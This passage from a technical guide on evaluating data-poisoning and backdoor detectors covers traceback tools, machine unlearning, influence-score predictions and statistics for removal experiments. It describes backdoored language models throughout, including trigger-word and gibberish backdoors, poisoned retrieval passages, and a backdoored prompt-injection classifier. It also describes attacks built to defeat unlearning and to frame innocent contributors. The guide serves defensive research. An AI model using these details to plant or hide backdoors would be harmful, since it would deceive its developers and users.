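| Witches' Brew | 1 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 0.91 | 25.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 4 | 0.91 | 0% | 0.84 | 0% |
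| Sleeper Agent | 1 | 0.89 | 35.3% | 1.00 | 79.4% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4 | 0.90 | 0.2% | 0.98 | 9.4% |

A tool can rank contributors very well and still be unable to flag any of them safely. For Witches' Brew with four malicious contributors, UTrace had an mRR of 1.00, so a malicious contributor came first every time. Yet no malicious contributor scored high enough to pass the threshold. An investigator could use the ranking to decide whom to look at first, but the scores wouldn't support an accusation.

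The results are also more mixed than Rose and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says that UTrace does better than unlearning on every attack except Sleeper Agent. When one contributor carried out the subpopulation attack, which targets a particular group of similar inputs, unlearning produced the better ranking and found more of the culprits. UTrace found more culprits than unlearning when several contributors shared the poison.

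That advantage makes sense because poison from the other contributors can keep the attack working after the model unlearns one contributor's data. A GAS score, computed at a fixed checkpoint, doesn't depend on how many other copies of a sample exist. An evaluator who tested only one malicious contributor at a time would miss this difference.

Rose and colleagues also designed attacks to defeat unlearning. One of them adds random labels to the poison and uses a trigger that changes every class to a different one. Against this attack, unlearning's ranking was close to random, with an mAP of 0.32 for one malicious contributor (chance is 0.29) and 0.53 for four (chance is also 0.53). UTrace's mAP stayed above 0.99.

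#### A stricter standard for accusations

Traceback needs a much lower false positive rate than filtering does, because wrongly naming a contributor can damage a business relationship or lead to legal action, while wrongly discarding a clean sample usually does the developer very little harm. The acceptable rate also depends on the number of contributors. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, tracing one failure will rarely flag an innocent contributor if there are ten, but will flag about one if there are 1,000.

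The threshold may not produce the intended rate of false accusations either. Rose and colleagues used mistakes by clean models to set it so that it would flag innocent contributors 0.1% of the time. When they traced real BadNets failures with one malicious contributor, unlearning flagged 2.47% of the innocent ones, while UTrace flagged 0.02%. With nine innocent contributors, unlearning's rate means about one false accusation in every four or five investigations. An evaluator therefore needs to measure false accusations on both ordinary errors and real attacks.

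Someone might also create a failure to get an innocent contributor blamed. Shan and colleagues call this a false flag attack and recommend that a person confirm the result, using reliable records of where the data came from, before anyone acts on it. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report failures are honest. A tool tested only on honest reports shouldn't be the sole basis for an accusation.

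### Traceback in language models

For a language model, the query is usually a prompt together with the bad response. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, which describes each training sample and each failure by the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the start of the response. The gradient shows how that representation would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT ranks the training samples by how similar they are to the failure in both representation and gradient.

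In one test, Li, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 250 of 5,000 ordinary instructions (5%) by adding the trigger "TY" and changing the tone of the response. In another, they mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset, then used the models' bad responses as queries. The table shows precision among the 10 and 250 highest-ranked samples for Llama-2-7B. A random ranking would have a precision of 5% throughout.

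| Method | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 | Harmful data, top 10 | Harmful data, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LESS | 12.1% | 7.2% | 90.4% | 24.0% |
| TracIn with normalised layers | 12.4% | 6.8% | 63.5% | 18.8% |
| TracIn | 3.8% | 6.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% |

Each dataset had 250 poison samples, so precision in the top 250 equals recall. LESS, another method that compares gradients, looks very good on the harmful data when judged by its top 10 samples, but its top 250 miss about three quarters of the poison. The gap between the two versions of TracIn supports Hammoudeh and Lowd's concern about gradient size. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that short responses tend to have larger gradients, which can rank them higher than they should be.

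RepT's scores are close to perfect, but the tests may be easy. Every backdoor query and poison sample contains "TY", so a text search for unusual words shared with the query might do just as well. In a third test, the poison was 100 questions about silver or Canada with wrong answers, written by GPT-4o, and the 900 clean samples came from a general instruction dataset. A tool could do well on this test by finding questions on the right topic, even if it couldn't tell wrong answers from right ones. Adding clean samples that answer similar questions correctly would make the test harder, and a text search would be a useful control.

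These scores also measure only whether the samples a method flags are the planted ones. They therefore don't establish Li, Zhao and colleagues' claim that RepT finds samples that "causally influence" the model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace language-model behaviour to training data, includes a more direct test of influence, in which the evaluator removes the 30 highest-ranked samples and retrains the model.

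If an attacker planted 250 samples, removing the 30 top-ranked samples would leave 220 of them even if the ranking were perfect, and the attack might work as well as before. A matched-size oracle, which removes 30 samples known to be poisoned, would show whether removing that many can change the behaviour at all.

#### Deleting text from a retrieval database

Some language models look up passages in a database before they answer. An attacker can poison the database instead of the training data, and *RAGForensics* (2025) deals with tracing a wrong answer back to the planted passages. The model's weights don't depend on the database, so an evaluator can delete the flagged passages and ask the question again without retraining the model.

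This makes it practical to run many more controls. For each question, the evaluator can compare the effect of deleting the flagged passages with the effect of deleting the same number of retrieved passages chosen at random. Random passages from the whole database would be a poor control because the model probably wouldn't have retrieved them. If the model's answers vary, the evaluator should ask each question several times.

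Redundant poison can still make a correct traceback look like a failure. Suppose the model reads five passages per question and an attacker has planted ten on the same subject. If the tool flags the five that the model read and the evaluator deletes them, the model may read the other five and still give the wrong answer. The evaluator can run the tool again on the new answer, delete what it flags, and repeat until the answer changes or the tool flags nothing more. As with repeated retraining, the evaluator should then ask the question several more times to check that the wrong answer doesn't come back.

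## Estimating a removal's effect without full retraining

The number of training runs in a removal experiment is:

attack instances × removal conditions × training seeds

Suppose an evaluator tests one detector on 20 attack instances with three seeds, under five conditions: removing nothing, the flagged set, a random set of the same size, a set of that size chosen by a simple score, and all the poison. This takes 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 training runs. Each extra detector adds three conditions, because its two controls must match the size of its own flagged set. Comparing four detectors therefore takes 14 conditions and 840 runs.

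Full retraining is practical for small image classifiers. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained one on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds. At twice that time per model, 840 runs would take about eight hours on one GPU. For a language model with billions of parameters, few evaluators would have the compute for even the 15 runs that one attack instance needs.

Instead of retraining the full model, evaluators can save compute by retraining only part of it, retraining a smaller model, making the existing model unlearn the flagged samples, or predicting the removal's effect from influence scores.

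### Retraining less

Rerunning only the last stage of training fully tests a removal if all the suspect data entered at that stage. Xiao and Aranguri could restart OLMo 2 just before its preference training because they were removing only preference pairs. If an attacker had also poisoned the pretraining data, the restarted model would already contain the backdoor, and a detector that found all the poison could look useless.

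Some methods instead retrain only the last few layers of the network. This assumes that the earlier layers learned nothing important from the poison, which may be false if they learned to recognise a backdoor's trigger.

A smaller model is a good substitute only if the attack works about equally well on it and depends on the same samples. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor is a favourable case because the same number of documents worked at every model size. In ToxScreen, however, attack success varied widely between models.

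Training the smaller model on less data can also leave too little poison for the attack to work. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, computed influence scores from four language models with 125 million parameters, training them on a random 38% of a large web corpus. That may be fine for choosing useful text, but if the corpus contained 250 gibberish documents, the sample would include only about 95 of them. Even 100 weren't enough in Souly and colleagues' tests, so the attack would probably fail before the evaluator removed anything. Keeping all the poison and sampling only the clean data avoids this, but it raises the poison's share of the data, which can strengthen some attacks.

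### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain samples. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, so that a company could delete someone's data without retraining from scratch. Poison Forensics uses it to search for responsible samples. Substituting unlearning for a removal experiment assumes that the updated model behaves like a retrained one.

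*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on eight unlearning methods. Each method was given the full list of poison samples and up to 10% of the original training compute. The models were GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on film reviews, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Most results are averages over eight runs for images and five for text.

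One of the attacks lowers accuracy on all images. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after unlearning with the full 10% budget:

| Model | 750 poison samples | 1,000 poison samples | 1,250 poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Trained further on the clean data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Last layers trained further on the clean data | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
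| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |

Retraining without the poison gave 89.24% accuracy. Further training on the clean data therefore recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old outputs on the poison while preserving its outputs on other data, recovered 50% to 74%.

Both methods that changed only the last layers made the poisoned model less accurate. An evaluator who relied on either would conclude that removing all the poison made the damage worse. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training updates from the poison, cut accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

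A method that works against one attack may fail against another. Further training on the clean data did well in the table but typically failed to remove targeted poison, though the model's general accuracy stayed high. None of the eight methods could undo all the attacks. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods, also found that their effectiveness against poison varies a lot with the type of attack and its settings.

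Pawelczyk and colleagues also built a test for traces of poison that don't change the model's behaviour. They added random noise to some training images and kept a record of it. They measured how closely the noise matched the changes to each original image that would most affect the trained model's error. The average match should be about zero if the model was never trained on the noise.

In one test with 750 noisy images, the average match had a size of 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, compared with 0.013 for fresh noise, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Most of the methods had done well on a standard privacy test, which uses a model's errors to infer whether it trained on a given sample. Passing that test is therefore weak evidence that an unlearned model can stand in for a retrained one.

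Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poison may move the model further than the same number of clean samples would, so that undoing it takes more training than the budget allows. It may also move the model in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. Their experiments with simple linear models support both explanations but are only indirect evidence about deep networks.

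If an attack survives unlearning of the flagged samples, those samples may still have caused it. The evaluator can check by unlearning the entire true poison set. If the attack survives that too, the unlearning method can't show whether the detector found the right samples.

### When only part of the poison is known

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied the harder case in which a developer has found only some of the bad data. They planted 500 backdoor images in CIFAR-10, with a small white patch as the trigger, and gave each method between 10% and 100% of those images. They then measured, over three seeds, how often the resulting model classified triggered images correctly.

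Retraining without 80% of the 500 poisoned images didn't remove the backdoor, because the remaining 100 were enough to keep it working. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) disabled the backdoor when given only 50 of the poisoned images. SSD finds weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. Many of the same weights also mattered for the other 450 images, so shrinking those weights disabled the whole backdoor.

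SSD is therefore useful for repairing a model, but it can badly mislead someone testing a detector. Suppose a detector finds only those 50 images. SSD would stop the attack, but retraining without those images would not, so the tester could wrongly conclude that removing them from the training data is enough.

Goel and colleagues also tried swapping the labels of half the cats and dogs in the training set. This time retraining helped more as they removed more of the mislabelled images, while SSD didn't help at all. They found that a few weights were extremely important for the backdoor, but the effect of the swapped labels was spread more evenly across the weights. SSD also lowered accuracy on images without the trigger by an average of 8.94 points in the CIFAR-10 backdoor test.

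The number of classes can matter too. SCRUB did much better on a medical dataset with only two classes, because moving the model away from the wrong label left only the right one. This result may not hold with ten classes.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) built on SSD and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% in its tests. It is a better way to repair a model, but it doesn't solve the problem for evaluators, because the more effectively a method disables poison it was never given, the less its result shows about removing only the samples the detector found.

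### Predicting a removal from influence scores

Influence scores can predict the result of training on a smaller dataset without changing the model at all. Most methods assume that the effects of individual samples add up:

predicted output = constant + sum of the scores of the samples that remain

The output could be the model's confidence in the attacker's label on one triggered image. To predict the output after removing the flagged samples, the evaluator adds up their scores and subtracts the total from the original output.

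Ilyas, Park and colleagues estimated such scores directly. They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, recorded which images each was trained on, and fitted the formula to the classifiers' outputs. They call the fitted formula a datamodel. Its predictions for new random halves correlated above 0.99 with the average outputs of models trained on those halves.

Training that many models defeats the purpose, which was to avoid 840 runs. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) instead used a few trained models to approximate the network with a simpler model, for which a known formula estimates the effect of leaving out each sample. They found that TRAK could predict as well as datamodels while taking 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.

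#### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also introduced the usual test of such predictions, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on one test input.
3. Predict each output from the influence scores.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and observed outputs, which compares only their order.
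5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other test inputs, using the same trained models, and average the correlations.

If there are no ties, the correlation for one input is:

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m × (m² − 1))

For example, suppose a training set has four samples with scores A = 3, B = 1, C = −1 and D = −2. There are six ways to keep half of them:

| Samples kept | Predicted output | Observed output | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
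|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| B, D | −1 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| C, D | −3 | −1.0 | 6 | 6 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) = 0.89.

Multiplying every score by 10 would leave the LDS unchanged but make the predicted effects ten times as large. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method can predict how far attack success will fall.

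Real tests use many more subsets. Park and colleagues recommend training 100 to 500 models. The software library for these methods, *dattri* (2024), uses 50 models trained on random halves of the data.

#### How accurate the predictions are

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts a removal's effect much more accurately than older methods, which only approximate how a small change in a sample's weight would affect the final model. *MAGIC* calculates this exactly by working backwards through every training step. It then assumes that removing the sample completely would have a proportional effect.

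MAGIC tested its method by removing a different random 1% of the training data each time. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, where existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the older methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy fell for larger removals, such as 20% of the data, because the effects were no longer proportional to the amount removed.

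Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial weights and the order of the data, so MAGIC predicts what would have happened in one particular training run, whereas the older methods predict an average over many runs. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25, because a prediction of the average can't capture variation specific to a single run.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model once, and it needs a new calculation for each test input. It therefore takes more computing than retraining after a single removal, but could save time when comparing many removals on the same attack. Averaging the model's error over all the triggered inputs should reduce the work to one calculation, since the method can handle any single number computed from the model.

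MAGIC also requires a training recipe that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard recipes don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't measure the effect of poison that the model trained on during those steps.

#### Noise in the score itself

A low LDS can also come from randomness in the retrained models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this effect. It uses ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which was close to the Spearman version in their tests:

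measured score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ / R)

R is the number of training runs per subset. λ is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from using different subsets. Setting the noise-free score to 1 gives the highest score that even a perfect method could expect:

| Model and data | λ | Highest score, one run per subset | Highest score, five runs per subset |
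|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question-answer pairs | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.45 would thus be almost perfect for CIFAR-10 with one run per subset, but mediocre for the other two. EK-FAC, an older method for approximating influence, scored 0.464 on the Wikipedia text with five runs, so noise explains little of its shortfall.

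Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least twice on each subset and estimating how much the runs differ. This let them reproduce the standard five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs. A second correction, for the limited number of subsets, made 32 subsets as informative as 96 in one test. Both corrections reduce the number of training runs needed to measure how good the predictions are, but they don't improve the predictions.

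### Why a high score may not carry over to poison

Random subsets all contain about the same share of the poison. In the 50,000-sample example with 500 poison samples, 95% of random halves would contain between 228 and 272 of them. The detector in that example leaves only 8. An LDS test with random halves therefore never covers a case close to the one the evaluator wants to predict.

A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) is most misleading when an attack works once the number of poison samples passes a threshold. If 100 poison samples are enough, the attack works in practically every random half of the training data. A method could then give every poison sample a score of zero and still get a high LDS by predicting the effects of the clean samples, even though it would wrongly predict that removing all the poison changes nothing. Measuring the model's confidence instead of counting successes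 can help, because confidence may keep changing after attack success has levelled off.

The effect of removing samples together may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) designed an attack in which the attacker plants poison along with other samples that hide its effect. The attacker later asks the developer to delete the hiding samples, which lets the poison take effect. Deleting only the poison would change little, and deleting both groups should leave the model safe. A method that adds the two separate effects would wrongly predict that deleting both groups triggers the attack.

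The average LDS also usually comes from ordinary test inputs, so a method could predict the model's outputs very well on 2,000 normal images and still fail on the few that contain the trigger.

Some evidence suggests that predictions can work for concentrated removals. Ilyas, Park and colleagues used datamodels to choose which training images to remove for a particular test image. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images was enough to make newly trained models misclassify the test image. But the removed images were ordinary, and poisoned images may be more redundant.

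A more relevant test varies the amount of poison in the training set, as when measuring an attack's threshold, and also removes different clean samples each time. The evaluator should then compare predicted and observed outputs on triggered inputs, checking both the size of the changes and their order.

### Screening cheaply and checking with full retraining

A practical compromise is to use a substitute on every attack instance, then fully retrain on a random sample of them. With 20 instances, 14 conditions and three seeds, fully retraining on five instances takes 210 runs instead of 840.

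The evaluator should draw the five removals for full retraining before seeing any screening results. If they check only the surprising cases, they will learn little about how well unlearning and retraining agree on the rest. If the test covers several types of attack, the selection should include each type, because unlearning can work on one and fail on another.

For the selected instances, the evaluator should report:

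- how often the substitute and full retraining agree on whether the attack stopped, using a limit on attack success set in advance
- the average and largest differences in attack success
- whether both methods rank the detectors in the same order

Retraining on five instances can reveal a substitute that is usually wrong, but it may miss less frequent errors. If the substitute were wrong on 8 of the 20 instances, a random five would include none of those eight about 5% of the time. Retraining on ten would take 420 runs, and if the substitute were wrong on four instances, it would miss all four about 4% of the time.

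If the two methods often disagree, the evaluator should base conclusions only on the fully retrained instances, even though there are fewer of them. The evaluator can also retrain on any other instance with a surprising screening result, but should leave it out of the agreement figures because they didn't choose it at random.

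## Reporting variation across attack instances and training runs

If an evaluator repeats a detector test, the results will change. How much they change, and what the repeats show, depends on which parts of the test are new in each repeat.

| Source of variation | How to repeat it | What the repeats help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Attack method | Test other kinds of attack | The detector works on more than one kind of attack |
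| Target | Use the same method with another target | The result doesn't depend on an easy target |
| Poison draw | Choose other samples to poison | The result doesn't depend on one lucky set of poison |
| Training seed | Train again on the same data | The removal changed the behaviour, rather than chance in training |
| Detector randomness | Run the detector again on the same data | The detector would flag much the same samples next time |
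| Test prompts | Give the same model more prompts | This one model behaves the same way on new prompts |

Ten training seeds on one attack instance give a good estimate of a detector's performance on that instance, but they don't show whether the detector would find another attack.

### How much single runs can differ

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured attack success with slightly different amounts of poison. The target was a small language model fine-tuned to spot prompt injections, which are instructions that try to hijack another model. The backdoor made it label an injection as harmless when the prompt began with a reference to a particular technical standard.

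With one run per setting, attack success was 1.7% with 10 poison samples and 100% with 25. Lelle then ran three seeds at each count from 15 to 24. Some of the results were:

| Poison samples | Average attack success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |

The apparent drop in attack success when the attacker adds a 22nd sample is probably noise, because the average success with 22 samples has a standard error of 21.7 / √3 = 12.5 points. Every model got the same 60 injections, so the test prompts don't explain the spread between runs.

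Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation goes from about half the measured value to six times it. Three runs are therefore too few to conclude that training is unstable with 22 poison samples and stable with 23.

One seed controlled the choice of poison samples, the initial weights and the order of the data. The standard deviations cover all three, so they can't show which matters most. The choice of poison samples could be important, since *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that it affects attack success, especially at low poisoning rates. An evaluator can separate its effect from that of the other two by making three poison draws and training on each with the same three seeds, which takes nine runs.

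The spread also depends on the model. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes a backdoor in image-text models that worked consistently on large models but only sometimes on a small one. An evaluator who saves compute by using a smaller model may therefore need more runs. When Lelle used a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, three runs with 25 poison samples gave attack success rates of about 97%, 90% and 30%. The average, 72%, isn't close to any of them, so it is better to list every result when there are so few runs.

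#### Ten filterings that left the same amount of poison

Results can vary even when recall is identical. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi et al., 2023) tested a filter for a model that recognises spoken commands. The attacker added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings and labelled them "left".

One experiment used the poison labels to make ten filtered datasets, each with 54 poison recordings remaining. Recall was 99% every time, but attack success had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Clean accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points.

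Thebaud and colleagues take this as a sign of relative stability. That is fair for testing whether a filter stops an attack that would otherwise succeed nearly every time, but it is less reassuring for comparing two filters with one run each. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of 5.8 × √2 = 8.2 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance.

### Why many prompts count as one training run

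Testing a model on more prompts gives a more precise measurement of that model, but doesn't show how another training run would have turned out. If a model learns a backdoor in only 60% of training runs, an evaluator who trains once might see the backdoor work on all of 10,000 prompts and still know almost nothing about how often training produces it.

Suppose a test has I attack instances, R training runs for each instance and P prompts for each model. If each model gets new prompts, the variance of the average attack success is:

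variance = (variance between instances) / I + (variance between runs) / (I × R) + (variance between prompts) / (I × R × P)

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding prompts shrinks only the last term. The table shows standard errors when the standard deviation is 20 points between instances, 10 between runs and 50 between prompts. Every row uses 3,000 prompts in total.

| Attack instances | Runs per instance | Prompts per model | Standard error |
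|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 22.4 points |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 20.1 points |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 11.7 points |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 6.6 points |
| 30 | 1 | 100 | 4.2 points |

For a claim about attacks in general, the evaluator does best to use the training runs on new attack instances. The evaluator should still train on some instances more than once, because with only one run per instance, they can't distinguish differences between attacks from chance variation in training.

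If an incident investigator cares about only one attack instance, the first term drops out. The standard error is then 2.0 points for 30 runs with 100 prompts each, compared with 10.0 points for one run with 3,000 prompts.

### What the OLMo 2 intervals leave out

Xiao and Aranguri calculated 95% intervals for their OLMo 2 results by resampling the 120 test prompts. They describe retraining once for each change to the data and report no repeats with other seeds. They also retrained on the unmodified data to get the baseline.

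| Pairs removed at random | Harmful responses | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | ± 0.36 points |
| 3,000 | 6.78% | ± 0.46 points |
| 12,000 | 8.18% | ± 0.49 points |
| 30,000 | 6.67% | ± 0.45 points |

The highest and lowest rates after random removal are 1.51 points apart. If the intervals covered every source of variation, the margin of error for that difference would be √(0.49² + 0.45²) = 0.67 points, and it should be smaller still because all the models got the same prompts.

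The removals ranged from 0.8% to 7.9% of the dataset, and this difference in size could explain part of the gap. But the rate rose and then fell as the removals grew, so size had no steady effect. The rest of the gap probably comes from which pairs were removed and from chance in training. One run per size isn't enough to separate these explanations.

The intervals look narrow even as a measure of variation between prompts. Treating all 12,000 responses (100 per prompt) as independent would give margins of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.45 points for the three random removals, and the published margins are almost exactly the same. But responses to the same prompt are usually similar, because some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer. Either the 120 prompts were unusually alike in how often they got harmful answers, or the intervals also leave out some of the variation between prompts.

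#### A rough allowance for training noise

If removal size made no difference, the three random removals would be repeats of one experiment, with an average of 7.21% and a standard deviation of 0.84 points. A 95% prediction interval for the next random removal is:

average ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. With three runs, t is 4.30 and the interval is 3.0% to 11.4%. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest gave 2.86%, just below the interval, while removing only the top 12,000 gave 3.30%, which is within it.

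Counting the baseline as a fourth repeat narrows the interval to 4.8–9.9%. Both results are then clearly outside it, but the 5.13% from removing the top 3,000 is still inside. A few more random removals would therefore have made the evidence much stronger.

Other results from the same study support the main finding. Xiao and Aranguri ranked pairs using their probe, a language-model judge and a gradient method, and used each ranking to remove 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs. All nine removals gave lower rates than any of the three random ones. If the choice of pairs made no difference, the chance of the random removals having the three highest rates out of twelve would be 1 in 220.

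That is good evidence that choosing the pairs helped, but not that the probe chose them best. At 30,000 pairs, the probe's rate was 0.75 points below the judge's, which is less than the standard deviation across the random removals.

### Standard errors when each attack either works or fails

Some attacks have a single target, so each trained model gives only a yes or a no. If an attack works in a share p of n independent instances, the standard error is:

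standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an attack that succeeds 40% of the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is 15.5 percentage points with 10 instances and 4.9 with 100. The 95% Wilson interval, which works fairly well for small samples, goes from 17% to 69% for 4 successes in 10 and from 31% to 50% for 40 in 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticise earlier poisoning papers for using samples so small that the error bars are wide.

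The standard error formula is misleading when every result is the same. If an attack fails in all 10 instances after filtering, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But an attack with a 26% success rate would still fail in all 10 about 5% of the time.

Ten instances with ten training seeds each generally give less information than 100 instances. If each instance either always works or never works, the extra seeds add nothing, and the standard error is still 15.5 points. If the outcome depends only on chance in training, the 100 runs are independent and the standard error is 4.9 points. Most attacks are probably somewhere in between.

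### Comparing two removals on the same instances

Evaluators should compare a detector with random removal on the same attack instances. Some attacks are much harder to stop than others, and pairing keeps those differences out of the comparison.

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 attack instances, having decided in advance what success rate counts as survival. The attack survives random removal in 16 instances, and in two of those 16 it also survives removal of the flagged set.

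| | Survives flagged removal | Stops after flagged removal |
|---|---|---|
| Survives random removal | 2 | 14 |
| Stops after random removal | 0 | 4 |

The six instances where both removals had the same result don't help to decide which is better. That leaves 14 instances where they differed, and flagged removal did better in all of them. If the two removals were equally good, each difference would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all 14 going the same way, in either direction, would be:

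p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁴ ≈ 0.0001

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. If flagged removal had done better in 11 of the 14 and random removal in the other 3, p would be 0.057. At least six instances must differ for p to fall below 0.05, since five differences in the same direction give 0.063. A test with only five attack instances therefore can't get p below 0.05, however good the detector is.

The evaluator should also report the size of the effect. Here, removing the flagged data lowered the share of attacks that survived by 70 percentage points, from 80% to 10%.

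The test treats the 20 instances as independent. If they are five targets for each of four attack methods, the result is convincing evidence about those four methods but weaker evidence about other methods.

### Resampling whole instances

Most attacks give each model a success rate instead of a yes or a no. The evaluator can then use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. The important thing is to resample attack instances and keep everything that belongs to an instance together:

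1. For each instance, average attack success over its training runs and prompts, separately for flagged and random removal.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get one difference per instance.
3. Draw as many instances as there were in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
4. Calculate the average difference in the draw.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

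For the 20 instances above, the differences are 14 ones and six zeros, and the interval is 50 to 90 percentage points.

Resampling prompts instead of attack instances can make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose removing flagged examples beats removing random ones by 90, 85, 80, 10 and 5 points on five attack instances, with 200 prompts for each model. The average is 54 points. Resampling prompts would give an interval no wider than about 50 to 58, while resampling attack instances gives 22 to 86.

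Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because a bootstrap doesn't work well with five instances. An ordinary t-interval on the same numbers runs from 1 to 107 points, which is too wide to be useful. The evaluator would do better to report all five differences, which show that the detector works very well on three attacks and hardly at all on two.

If an instance has several random removals, they should stay together in the resampling too. They help estimate the result for that instance but don't count as new instances.

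### Averages and worst cases

A detector's average recall may not be close to its recall on any single attack. In Li and colleagues' comparison, CLIPScore filtering had an average recall of 36.5%, but it found more than 93% of the poison in six of the 19 attack configurations and less than 27% in the other 13. The average would therefore be a poor guide to how much poison it would find in another attack.

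The speech-command filter has a similar problem. Thebaud and colleagues tested it on 11 versions of the attack, each of which succeeded at least 97% of the time without a defence. Some of the results after filtering were:

| Version of the attack | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|
| Original, with a clap at 10% volume | 0.25% |
| Clap at 2% volume | 0.49% |
| Music | 20.83% |
| Dog bark | 22.06% |
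| Clap at 50% volume | 99.51% |

The abstract reports a drop from 99.75% to 0.25% for the original attack. Across all 11 versions, the median is 0.5%, the average is 13.9% and the worst result is 99.5%. An attacker who knew about the filter would use a louder clap.

The filter removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings that contained the loud clap. It groups similar recordings and discards those whose label differs from the majority in their group. The loud clap probably made the poisoned recordings so similar to each other that they formed their own groups, where "left" was the majority label.

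The worst-case result matters most when an attacker can choose the attack, while the average is more useful to someone who expects a mixture of attacks like the one in the test. Both depend on which attacks the evaluator included. Testing more attacks tends to make the worst-case result worse, so evaluators should report the number of attacks next to it.

The worst result can also be partly due to chance. If 20 instances all had the same true attack success rate, and single runs varied with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, the worst of the 20 would on average be about 11 points above the true rate. The evaluator should therefore train again on the worst instance with new seeds and report the original and new results.

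Another option is to count the instances that meet a fixed standard. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin et al., 2023) reports that its defence cut attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. This count is easier to interpret than an average, but it doesn't show whether the attack worked 2% or 100% of the time in the other 31.

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard in 19 configurations. After filtering, the attack measure was at most 1% in 13 of them and at most 10% in 17, but the worst result was 94.0%, for ToxicTextCLIP. Evaluations should also report both typical and worst-case losses of clean data, since TraceGuard removed 5.4% of clean samples on average but 16.2% in the worst configuration.

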